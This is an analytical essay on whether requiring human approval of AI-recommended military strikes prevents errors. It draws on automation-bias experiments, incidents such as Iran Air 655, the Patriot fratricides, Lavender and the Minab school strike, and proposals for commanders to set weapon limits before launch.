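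The students with the hard task overrated their own eyesight and would have done better to follow the light every time. An operator with the same habit would overrule a weapon's correct identifications, sparing some real targets and approving attacks on people the machine had rightly left alone. These were students sorting rectangles for a small payment, so the percentages may not carry over to soldiers, but the results show that people do not always trust machines too much.

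### Experiments with targets

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found that people trusted a robot far too much in a simulated drone war. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images of places in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one image again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had. The robot gave its own answer, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. They did not know that the robot's answers were random.

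When the robot disagreed, the 135 people in the first experiment reversed their identification 58% of the time, and the 423 people in the second did so 67% of the time. In those rounds their accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second. People were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", which favours the human check.

The task was quite artificial. No real targeting procedure requires an operator to remember a symbol shown for less than a second, and the participants were not soldiers. They had no way to check the robot's assessment or learn whether it was right. The study is therefore most relevant to a reviewer who sees only a display and never learns who was killed.

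In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave people a better chance to check. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. Each cadet answered, received advice from what they were told was an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

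In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against a guide, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, though this may partly reflect confidence in their first answers.

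The cadets also changed their answers more often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). For the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%.

Training may explain the cadets' advantage, but the study cannot prove it. The cadets had volunteered, knew more about AI and did better in practice rounds. The researchers had surveyed the public in 2022, three years before the cadets. The experiment tested only whether people accept bad advice, not whether they would notice something the machine had not reported, such as a bus pulling up beside the target.

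Judging whether an attack is worth the harm to civilians is a different skill from identifying an aircraft. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 US military cadets who worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing more civilians, 30 cadets changed their answer. The share who changed was 49% with the robot and 48% with the human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again.

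About half of the cadets were easily swayed, though the group was not especially deferential to a machine. Kahn and colleagues likewise found almost no difference in how their cadets responded to AI and human advice. A confirmation rule that replaced the machine's recommendation with a human analyst's might leave the reviewer just as easily swayed.

### What makes people check

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. A weapon's display should therefore make refusing at least as easy as approving.

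People seem less prone to automation bias when they have a stake in the answer. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the task. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own jobs. Soldiers deciding whom to kill surely have a stake, but an operator on the two-hundredth approval of a shift may start to care more about finishing quickly, as an online worker might.

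*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that explanations can increase over-reliance on a machine, but that they reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. A note reading "armed, 94% confidence" may only make an operator feel more certain, whereas marking the part of the image that the software identified as a rifle gives them something to check.

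Forcing people to stop and think can also reduce over-trust, as it did in an experiment on planning healthy meals by Buçinca and colleagues, which Holbrook and colleagues cite. One method is to make people decide before they see the machine's advice. This is promising but may not be enough, since Holbrook's participants did decide first and still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. They had nothing to check the robot's advice against, whereas Kahn's cadets had a guide to the aircraft. The tasks and participants differed in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that delay works best when people have evidence to examine during it.

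A weapon also makes it difficult for an operator to form an independent first judgment. By the time the operator sees a van on the screen, the machine has usually selected it from hundreds. Even if the display hides the label "hostile", the operator can still tell that the machine singled out that van.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also suggests that organisations ask reviewers to give a reason when they agree as well as when they disagree, limit reviewers' workload, and audit a sample of approvals for rubber-stamping. Auditing approvals seems especially useful for weapons, because an army may investigate a refusal that let an enemy escape but never re-examine an approval that seemed to go smoothly.

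### Supervising a machine nobody can follow

Some critics think none of this can work with modern AI. These systems learn their own rules from data, and even their developers often cannot explain a particular output. Maoz (2026), in *Why Having ‘Humans in the Loop’ in an AI War*, calls human oversight an illusion for this reason. He argues that people who do not understand how AI works inside are "effectively flying blind". Villar (2026), in *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line*, objects that Anthropic, in refusing to power fully autonomous weapons, seems to treat the mere presence of a human authoriser as the central safeguard.

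The problem is worse for AI agents, which plan and act over many steps. BABL AI's *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, a summary of a paper on using such agents for targeting, argues that no person could oversee in real time an agent that handles thousands of data streams. The overseer would need a second AI system to follow the first, and would then have to decide whether to trust the second.

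Soldiers have long relied on aids whose workings they could not follow in the moment. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* traces this reliance from the Norden bombsight of the Second World War, which calculated when to release bombs, through laser-guided and satellite-guided bombs to software that recognises targets. The history shows that a person can use a tool sensibly without understanding it. But the bombsight calculated how to hit a target that someone had already chosen, while target-recognition software helps to choose the target, so its mistakes can lead to the wrong person being targeted.

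Another difficulty, raised in an essay in War on the Rocks, is that good advice may look wrong. During the American Civil War, General Sherman doubted Grant's plan to march on Vicksburg without a protected line of retreat, but he followed orders and the plan worked. A commander who vetoed every machine proposal they could not understand would sometimes veto a brilliant one. That is a fair point about strategy but a poor reason to approve a strike on a particular person, where an unexplained recommendation may be an error.

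The software's opacity matters most when a weapon selects individual people by inference, and much less when it recognises military equipment in plain view. A trained operator with a clear picture can check whether a vehicle is a tank without knowing how the software identified it. But if the software labels a man as a member of an armed group because of his phone calls and movements, there may be nothing in the picture to confirm or refute the label. The operator would need the underlying records, time to study them and some idea of how many innocent people have similar ones.

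An operator who cannot check the claim can still ask how often the system has been right before. The West Point cadets did something similar when they gave more weight to a well-tested adviser. But a test record is an average, so the operator cannot use it to determine whether the system is wrong about the man on the screen. The record may also come from another country and a different enemy.

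## What has human approval prevented or missed in actual wars?

In the best-known mistaken attacks involving computerised targeting, a person approved the shot. Some of these people misread accurate information, while others trusted a wrong label or relied on old data. People have also stopped false alarms by doubting them, most famously in a Soviet bunker in 1983. Such successes are harder to find because a refused attack usually leaves no wreckage and leads to no inquiry.

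### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. Seven minutes later the ship's crew shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and can direct missiles at them.

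Aegis recorded the important facts correctly. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) drew on the ship's data tapes, which show the airliner climbing steadily inside its air corridor and transmitting the code the airport tower had assigned it. Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft, and its makers had never said it could. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the inquiry that identifying the type was "still a matter for human judgment."

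The crew misidentified the airliner early. An operator checking the aircraft's signals on a separate device saw a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The device was probably still set to the airport's range, where it may have picked up another aircraft. The operator announced an F-14, and the crew continued to treat the airliner as one. The mistake was plausible because Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and American intelligence had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. The airliner was also 27 minutes behind any scheduled departure, and its pilots did not answer repeated radio warnings.

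The captain, Will Rogers, heard about the aircraft about four minutes before he decided to fire, and spent most of that time on the gunboats and a jammed gun. He had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but held off because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. When one officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard.

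Then a crew member began reporting that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, when it was actually climbing past 11,000 feet. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed on the report without checking his console, which would have shown the altitude rising. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, judged that Rogers had less than a minute to make the final decision.

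Crist thought the false report that the aircraft was descending may have been pivotal. Crowe thought Rogers would probably have fired without it, and considered his decision reasonable given what his crew had told him. Crowe's first public statement had repeated the crew's mistakes. He said the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its usual corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

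Rogers told the admiral commanding the regional task force that he intended to shoot down an F-14, and asked whether the admiral agreed. The admiral did, provided that the ship warned the aircraft first. His staff had no time to verify the identification, so this second approval relied entirely on the crew's mistake.

About 18 miles away, the captain of the frigate USS Sides was watching the same aircraft and decided it was no threat. He considered how far from his ship it would pass, the F-14's ability to attack ships, the absence of radar signals, and past experience. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as a flight carrying Muslim pilgrims and telling the tactical officer, who did not remember this. The comparison is slightly unfair to Rogers, since the Sides was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not heading straight for it. But someone with similar information could reach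 the right answer in the time available.

It is still uncertain why the crew thought the airliner was descending. The inquiry's medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress reject information that does not fit the attack they expect. *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, describes two other explanations. One is that somebody read out the shrinking distance to the aircraft as if it were the altitude. The other is that Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen the American aircraft descending.

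The displays made such mistakes easier to make. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that developed Aegis, had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for an indicator that would show this directly. The large screens in front of the captain could not show live altitude.

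### Patriot crews and allied aircraft

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the Patriot, an American air-defence system, shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. The computer had misclassified the aircraft, whereas the computer data on the Vincennes had been sound.

The first aircraft, a British Tornado, was descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the Patriot crew's radar indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was coming directly at them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing the pilot and navigator.

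Almost everything the crew might have used to check the symbol was missing or faulty. The Tornado's identification equipment had failed, probably because it had lost power, and the cockpit showed no warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification method that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

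The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was also very broad, because its makers had based it on missiles from around the world instead of those Iraq was known to have. The army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real. US Central Command found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and fired in "perceived self-defense" (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

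On 2 April, three groups of people mistook an American F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White for an Iraqi missile. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery near Karbala identified the jet as a missile and told a command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later a second battery reached the same conclusion and decided the missile was heading for it. According to the military's summary, the reports made everyone "increasingly confident". The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed White.

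The agreement between the batteries was much weaker evidence than it seemed. *Machine Failing* explains that when Patriot radars close together tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could create a false missile track. The crews were also not independent checks on one another, because they had the same kind of radar and the same training, and each had heard that others agreed.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted that Patriot crews should have expected to see an enemy only rarely. In 30 days of war, they engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile. The Patriot's largely automatic operating procedure was designed for heavy missile attacks. It worked well against the nine missiles, at least eight of which were successfully intercepted and none of which caused any damage. The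 board still wanted operators to have more oversight and control, supported by new displays and training. It also complained that exercises had repeatedly shown that the electronic identification system performed poorly, and that nobody had fixed it.

American crews still make such mistakes. In December 2024, during a period of missile and drone attacks by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit another. The downed jet's two crew members survived. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* quotes the Navy's finding that a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser" contributed, which presumably means that nobody challenged the misidentification firmly enough. On the Vincennes, an officer did suggest that the aircraft might be commercial, but that one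 remark did not change the decision.

### Lavender and the war in Gaza

Air-defence crews have minutes or seconds to decide because something may be about to hit them. The officers who approved bombing targets in Gaza did not usually face such a threat, yet some reportedly spent less time on each decision than the Patriot crew had.

The main evidence is an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, which +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published in April 2024. It rests on anonymous accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that began in October 2023. They described a system called Lavender that used surveillance data to rate how likely each person in Gaza was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. Another system, the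 Gospel, recommended buildings as targets, and a third, "Where's Daddy?", alerted the army when a suspected militant entered his family's home.

According to these officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred of Lavender's choices, found about 90% were correct, and then authorised its wide use. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person and described his role as a "stamp of approval". Often the only check was that the target was male. The people wrongly selected reportedly included police officers, civil-defence workers, and people who shared a name or had once shared a phone with a militant.

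The Israeli army denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful. The two accounts of Lavender are partly compatible, since a database that combines intelligence about people could also give each person a score. But they contradict each other about what the analysts did, and the army has not published the records that might show which is correct. The 20 seconds and the 10% error rate therefore remain allegations, though they are detailed and come from several people who said they had been directly involved.

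If these figures are accurate, one person could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks, and about 3,700 of the names were wrong. The number of people wrongly killed could differ from 3,700, because the army did not attack everyone on the list and a bomb that hit the right man might also kill his family. The officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant. Under that rule, a reviewer could have identified the militant correctly and still approved a strike expected to kill that many civilians.

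### Iran and the Minab school

The United States used AI-assisted targeting on a large scale when it and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Its main tool was the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that gathers intelligence and helps plan strikes. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports that the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets with its help in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. According to the legal blog Völkerrechtsblog, American officials confirmed that AI processed intelligence and helped analysts identify potential targets.

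A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. People could have spent longer than that on each, since many worked in parallel and planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed, and that their users may have been unable to keep up.

On the first day, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The Associated Press later put the death toll at more than 100 schoolchildren, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths in all, and other totals range from 150 to 175. Pentagon investigators identified the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile, which is not autonomous because people supply its coordinates.

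The best-supported explanation is that the strike relied on outdated intelligence. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The school had once been part of the neighboring Iranian base, which American forces were attacking, and officers at Central Command had derived the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency information. Two sources gave Reuters (2026) a similar account, and a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a probable intelligence error. All three reports relied on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon has not published the inquiry.

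Satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch at the site. An American analyst recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system with no connection to the main military intelligence database. These details come from American press reports in September, which 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese news article, summarises. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays an allegation three sources made to CNN that the software for developing targets had contained alerts about old intelligence, and that senior officers, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to check it again.

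AI's role is less clear. Völkerrechtsblog reports that the internal investigation denied that the technology had caused the misidentification. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg's sources also said that Pentagon investigators blamed over-reliance on AI, staffing cuts and old imagery, according to a partisan newsletter article, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, though this was his opinion and not a finding.

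These accounts may be compatible, because people could have relied on Maven too much even if it did not introduce the error. Some Central Command staff had reportedly expected the software to flag outdated or inconsistent information, but Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in intelligence.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence breached the duty, under the law of armed conflict, to take all feasible precautions. The UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. By September, Central Command had tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software could be good at detecting when a target's file is older than the latest picture of it.

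### When someone doubted the machine

In the most famous refusal, an officer rejected a warning of attack rather than a target. On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet bunker that monitored early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched one nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he correctly told them it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had probably triggered the warning.

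Petrov later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that the satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He also said he had been far from certain. He could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have stopped to check even if he had reported an attack, so nobody can say that he alone prevented a nuclear war. But he checked the machine's output against a second sensor and what he knew about the world, which is what supporters of human confirmation hope a person will do.

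The United States had a similar scare in 1979, when data from a training tape got into its missile-warning computers and looked like a major Soviet attack. *Machine Failing* notes that American forces had begun preparing to retaliate. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no sign of an attack, and stood the forces down.

Even on the Vincennes, Rogers's doubt delayed the shot by perhaps a minute. He let the airliner pass the point at which he had said he would fire, because one of the signs he expected was missing. Nobody used the extra time to check the airliner's altitude.

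*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a battlefield account by former US Army Ranger Ray Ramos, shows how hard it can be to doubt when all the evidence agrees. Ramos describes leading a platoon in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they shot at the wrong position and wounded two Rangers. A panicked radio call alerted him to the mistake, and he immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

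No targeting software misled Ramos, and he thinks a system that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have helped. He still wants a person to make the decision in ground combat, where a child crouching by a road might be playing, injured or planting a bomb. After the shooting, he recognised the error and accepted blame for it.

Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in simpler settings such as the open ocean or structured airspace, but past conflicts give some reason for caution there too. Commercial air routes covered at least half of the Persian Gulf's navigable waters in 1988, and the Patriot crews in 2003 were monitoring airspace with many friendly aircraft in it.

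### What a confirmation rule could reach

Most of these disasters had several causes, so the same case can appear under more than one heading.

| Failure | Where it occurred | What a confirmation rule could do |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | Vincennes, Tornado | Little, unless the crew can safely wait |
| Bad data | Minab, Tornado | Help only if the reviewer has to consult another source |
| Misplaced trust | F/A-18 in 2003; reportedly Lavender and Minab | Help if reviewers know which errors the system makes and which checks it does not do |
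| Pressure to approve | Reportedly Lavender and Minab | Little, unless refusing is safe for the reviewer and the workload is limited |
| Plain human error | Vincennes, Ramos's platoon | Help if a second person checks the evidence, though that person can also make mistakes |

A rule requiring only human approval would not have changed any of these attacks, because a human had approved each one. A stricter rule might have saved the children in Minab. Their school was a fixed building that had looked like a school for years, and a reviewer with a recent satellite photograph and a few minutes could probably have seen the football pitch. On the Vincennes, requiring the air-warfare officer to read the altitude from the console before recommending an attack would have taken a few seconds. It is less certain that this would have saved Flight 655, since Crowe thought Rogers would have fired anyway.

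The Tornado is the hardest case for such a rule because the second source, the aircraft's identification equipment, was broken. The missile crew needed a wider view of the airspace, narrower criteria in the software, or permission to wait. All three depended on decisions other people had made before the night of the attack.

These cases don't show how often human approval works. They are famous because many people died, because the victims were allies, or because the world might have ended. Nobody has a comparable list of the strikes that operators turned down or correctly approved. The data on the Patriot are unusually good, but even its friendly-fire rate depends on what is counted. *Machine Failing* puts friendly fire at 25% of the system's 12 engagements in the war, but one of those was an American F-16 firing on a Patriot battery. Counting only the times Patriot crews fired, the figure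 is two in 11, or 18%. The rate per coalition flight is about one in 20,000.

Refusals can also be mistakes. An operator who wrongly rejects a real target may cause deaths later and elsewhere, which an inquiry is unlikely to trace to that decision. To estimate how often reviewers are wrong, an army would have to record every recommendation, what the reviewer decided and what was really there, including for a random sample of cases where nothing seemed to go wrong. The repository of failures and near misses in the Senate committee's draft would supply only part of that information.

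## Can a human decide before launch instead of at each attack?

A commander can sometimes decide in advance what a weapon may attack, where, for how long and how many times, and then launch it without anyone approving each strike. These limits can protect civilians well where few are likely to appear, but poorly in a town. Defenders of this approach argue that confirming every attack is often impractical and that the humans who would do it are unreliable anyway.

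### Why confirmation may be impractical

If a drone needs permission to fire, an enemy can stop it by jamming its radio link. Drones in Ukraine now commonly fly without a constant live link, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026).

Jamming does not always rule out confirmation. Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* describes weapons that needed a person to choose the target but could then navigate, keep going under jamming and complete the strike by themselves. Such weapons satisfy a confirmation rule as long as the operator sees the target before the link fails. They do not help an army that wants to send drones deep into jammed territory to find targets nobody has seen yet.

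Confirmation is harder to require in missile defence. A subsonic missile flying at 300 metres per second covers two kilometres in under seven seconds. If eight arrived together, a sailor who had to approve each shot would have less than a second per missile. Very slow missions have the opposite problem. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, points out that people lose concentration when a machine does almost nothing for long periods, as when an underwater drone crosses the deep ocean at a few knots.

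One operator may also have to run many drones. Devitt cites the military writer Mick Ryan, who imagines a task force of a few hundred people with several thousand robots. If one operator ran 50 drones and each found a possible target every ten minutes, the operator would have 12 seconds for each decision. An army could give operators more time by training more of them or flying fewer drones, but both are harder for a country with fewer soldiers than its enemy.

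Soldiers already use weapons they cannot call back, such as grenades and artillery shells, and few people think these are outside human control. They differ from autonomous drones mostly in how soon they strike. A shell usually lands within a minute or two, so the gunner's judgment has little time to go out of date, whereas a drone might search for hours.

### Control without supervision

*Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (Wood, 2026, Ethics and Information Technology) defends "off-the-loop" weapons, which nobody can guide or override after launch. In one of the article's main examples, someone who sets an office thermostat to 72°F controls the temperature without approving every burst of heat. If a colleague with a medical condition falls ill because the room is too cold, the person who set the thermostat was thoughtless but did not lose control of it.

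In the same way, Wood argues, a commander who sets the rules a weapon follows also controls the resulting attacks. The article uses Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. A human has to be in the policy loop but does not have to be in the firing loop.

The campaign group Article 36 and others demand human control over "individual attacks". Wood calls this a ban in disguise because, taken literally, it would forbid many of the anti-missile systems that armed forces already use. That is a fair criticism of a rule with no exceptions, but a rule could exempt missile defences and still require confirmation before an attack on people or vehicles.

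In practice, the argument relies on limiting what a weapon can attack before it is launched. A weapon that carries one grenade cannot bring down an apartment block, and one with a range of five miles cannot reach a city 50 miles away. Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A responsible commander would keep it away from building sites, or release it only at night, when the bulldozers are idle. The commander could also add a camera, raise the confidence level required to fire, or load a list of markings the weapon must never attack.

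An extra sensor, like a second human reviewer, helps much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Radar, microphones and ground-vibration sensors might all mistake a bulldozer for a tank, because both are heavy vehicles with loud engines.

Wood also thinks that launching an autonomous weapon can involve more human judgment than approving targets from a list. The person who plans the launch has to think about the targets, the bystanders and the ways the weapon could fail, while the person approving suggestions may defer to the software. The evidence on automation bias gives this some support. But a planner can also defer to software. If a program showed only enemy tanks in a grid square and the commander sent the weapon there without checking, software would have replaced human judgment at the planning stage.

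The argument's main weakness is its low standard for control. Wood accepts that someone who fires blindly into the air controls the gun, though their use of it is criminal, and that a commander who knowingly risks hitting a bulldozer controls the weapon that hits it. This standard answers the fear of a responsibility gap fairly well because it identifies someone to blame, but it does not make the bulldozer driver any safer.

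Wood does not claim that armies should use these weapons. Wood assumes that their users are competent and act in good faith, and that the weapons do not learn in the field. Assuming good faith is reasonable when asking whether control is possible at all. But a law also has to work for a tired officer with a deadline, who may mean well and still set too large a search area.

### Are people any better?

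In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the international law professor Heller (2023) argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally and never panics. Real soldiers are biased, emotional and physically limited, especially in combat. Heller concludes that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law of armed conflict better than people do.

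Plenty of evidence supports the premise about people. The crew of the Vincennes misread accurate data, and participants in several experiments abandoned correct answers when a machine gave a different one.

The prediction about machines is less well supported. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (Schwarz and Renic, 2025), a reply to Heller, traces two of his accuracy figures to the companies selling the technology. One was a 94.78% score for recognising objects. The other, "nearly 95%", came from a promotional video for a product that detects concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls. Neither figure was measured on a battlefield against an enemy trying to fool the sensor.

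AI has improved a lot since 2023, so machines may now do better than this. Heller also holds that some central parts of distinction, including recognising surrender, involve "little more than object recognition", as Schwarz and Renic quote him. That seems too simple. It is easy to recognise surrender when a man walks forward with his hands up, but a tank crew that has stopped firing and opened its hatches may be surrendering or may just want some air. A convincing test would have soldiers and machines judge the same realistic scenes, including ones designed to deceive them.

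People can also do better than the law requires. In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Devitt (2021) retells a story from Paul Scharre, who served with an American sniper team in Afghanistan. A little girl herding goats circled the team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers did not shoot her, although the law might have allowed it. A machine that followed the law perfectly might have fired. A commander could forbid attacks on children in advance, but would have to think of the possibility and have a weapon that could recognise a child.

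Heller's doubts about human judgment also apply to the people who write a weapon's instructions. Planners have biases, and one mistake in a target profile can affect every weapon that uses it. But planners have advantages that the captain of the Vincennes lacked, such as time and colleagues who can object. Heller's argument is therefore a better reason to have people decide at a calmer moment than to take the decisions away from them.

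### An advance control directive

Devitt proposes making the decision earlier through a formal document called an advance control directive. It is based on the advance care directive, in which patients record which medical treatments they would want or refuse if they later became unable to decide. A commander would similarly record what a weapon may do when nobody can supervise it. The document would describe the weapon, the missions and conditions it is fit for, the legal rules, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and who is responsible for what. It would also cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged weapons, and the records the weapon must keep.

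An invented mission shows how this might work, with steps that mostly follow Devitt's planning process. An army expects enemy tanks to cross a valley at night. Jamming will cut off contact with the army's drone, which carries four small missiles.

1. The commander brings together lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and officers who know the area. They study the terrain and the usual traffic, and find a construction yard at the southern end of the valley.
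2. They run the mission in a simulator, slowed down so that they can examine each step. They include awkward cases, such as an ambulance, a bulldozer leaving the yard, and a tank parked beside a house.
3. The simulated drone attacks the bulldozer. The team cuts the southern end out of the search area, which leaves 12 square kilometres.
4. The commander sets the limits. The drone may attack only tanks, only inside the area, only between 1 and 3 a.m., and no more than four times. It may not fire within 300 metres of a building or a person on foot. If a sensor fails, it must stop attacking and fly home. At 3 a.m. it disarms itself.
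5. The commander signs the directive, and technicians check that the drone's software contains the same limits. A more senior commander reads a summary and accepts ultimate responsibility.
6. Just before launch, an officer compares a new aerial photograph with the plan. If refugees have camped in the valley, the commander cancels the mission.
7. The drone records what it detects and does. When it returns, the team compares the record with the directive and corrects the next one.

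The limits on area and time matter because their effects multiply. Suppose a bulldozer or tractor enters the search area once every 20 hours at night, and the drone would mistake half of these vehicles for tanks. A two-hour mission would then cause a wrongful attack one time in 20 on average. Doubling both the area and the time would raise that to one in five. By day, with one such vehicle an hour, a two-hour mission over the original area would average one wrongful attack. The limit of four missiles caps the harm from any one mission.

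Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that advance care directives in medicine do not improve the outcomes that matter, partly because patients' conditions change quickly and in ways nobody planned for. Machines may be easier to plan for, since commanders can restrict them to a few functions and they cannot change their minds about the agreement. The comparison is also morally flawed, because patients sign directives about their own bodies, while a tractor driver in the valley has not agreed to anything.

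### The drones near Bakhmut

A reported test in Ukraine involved far looser instructions. Around mid-2024, Ukrainian forces reportedly sent ten quadcopters towards Russian positions near Bakhmut and switched them to an AI "Terminator mode". The drones cut their communications and searched for targets by themselves. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), the test became public on 10 June 2026, when New Scientist reported that the drones had orders to destroy anything in a given area.

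The source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, an article from the state-backed Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." Operators flew other drones over the area after the attack and found that it had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck.

Kokhanovskyy's account is the only public evidence that this happened, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. He also has a stake in the issue. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones and wants Ukraine to change its rules, which require a person to verify targets in the final stage.

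If the account is true, the commander chose where the drones would search, and sending only ten probably limited the number of attacks. Apparently nothing limited the type of target. Nobody has said publicly when the drones would have shut down. Any protection other people had came almost entirely from the choice of area.

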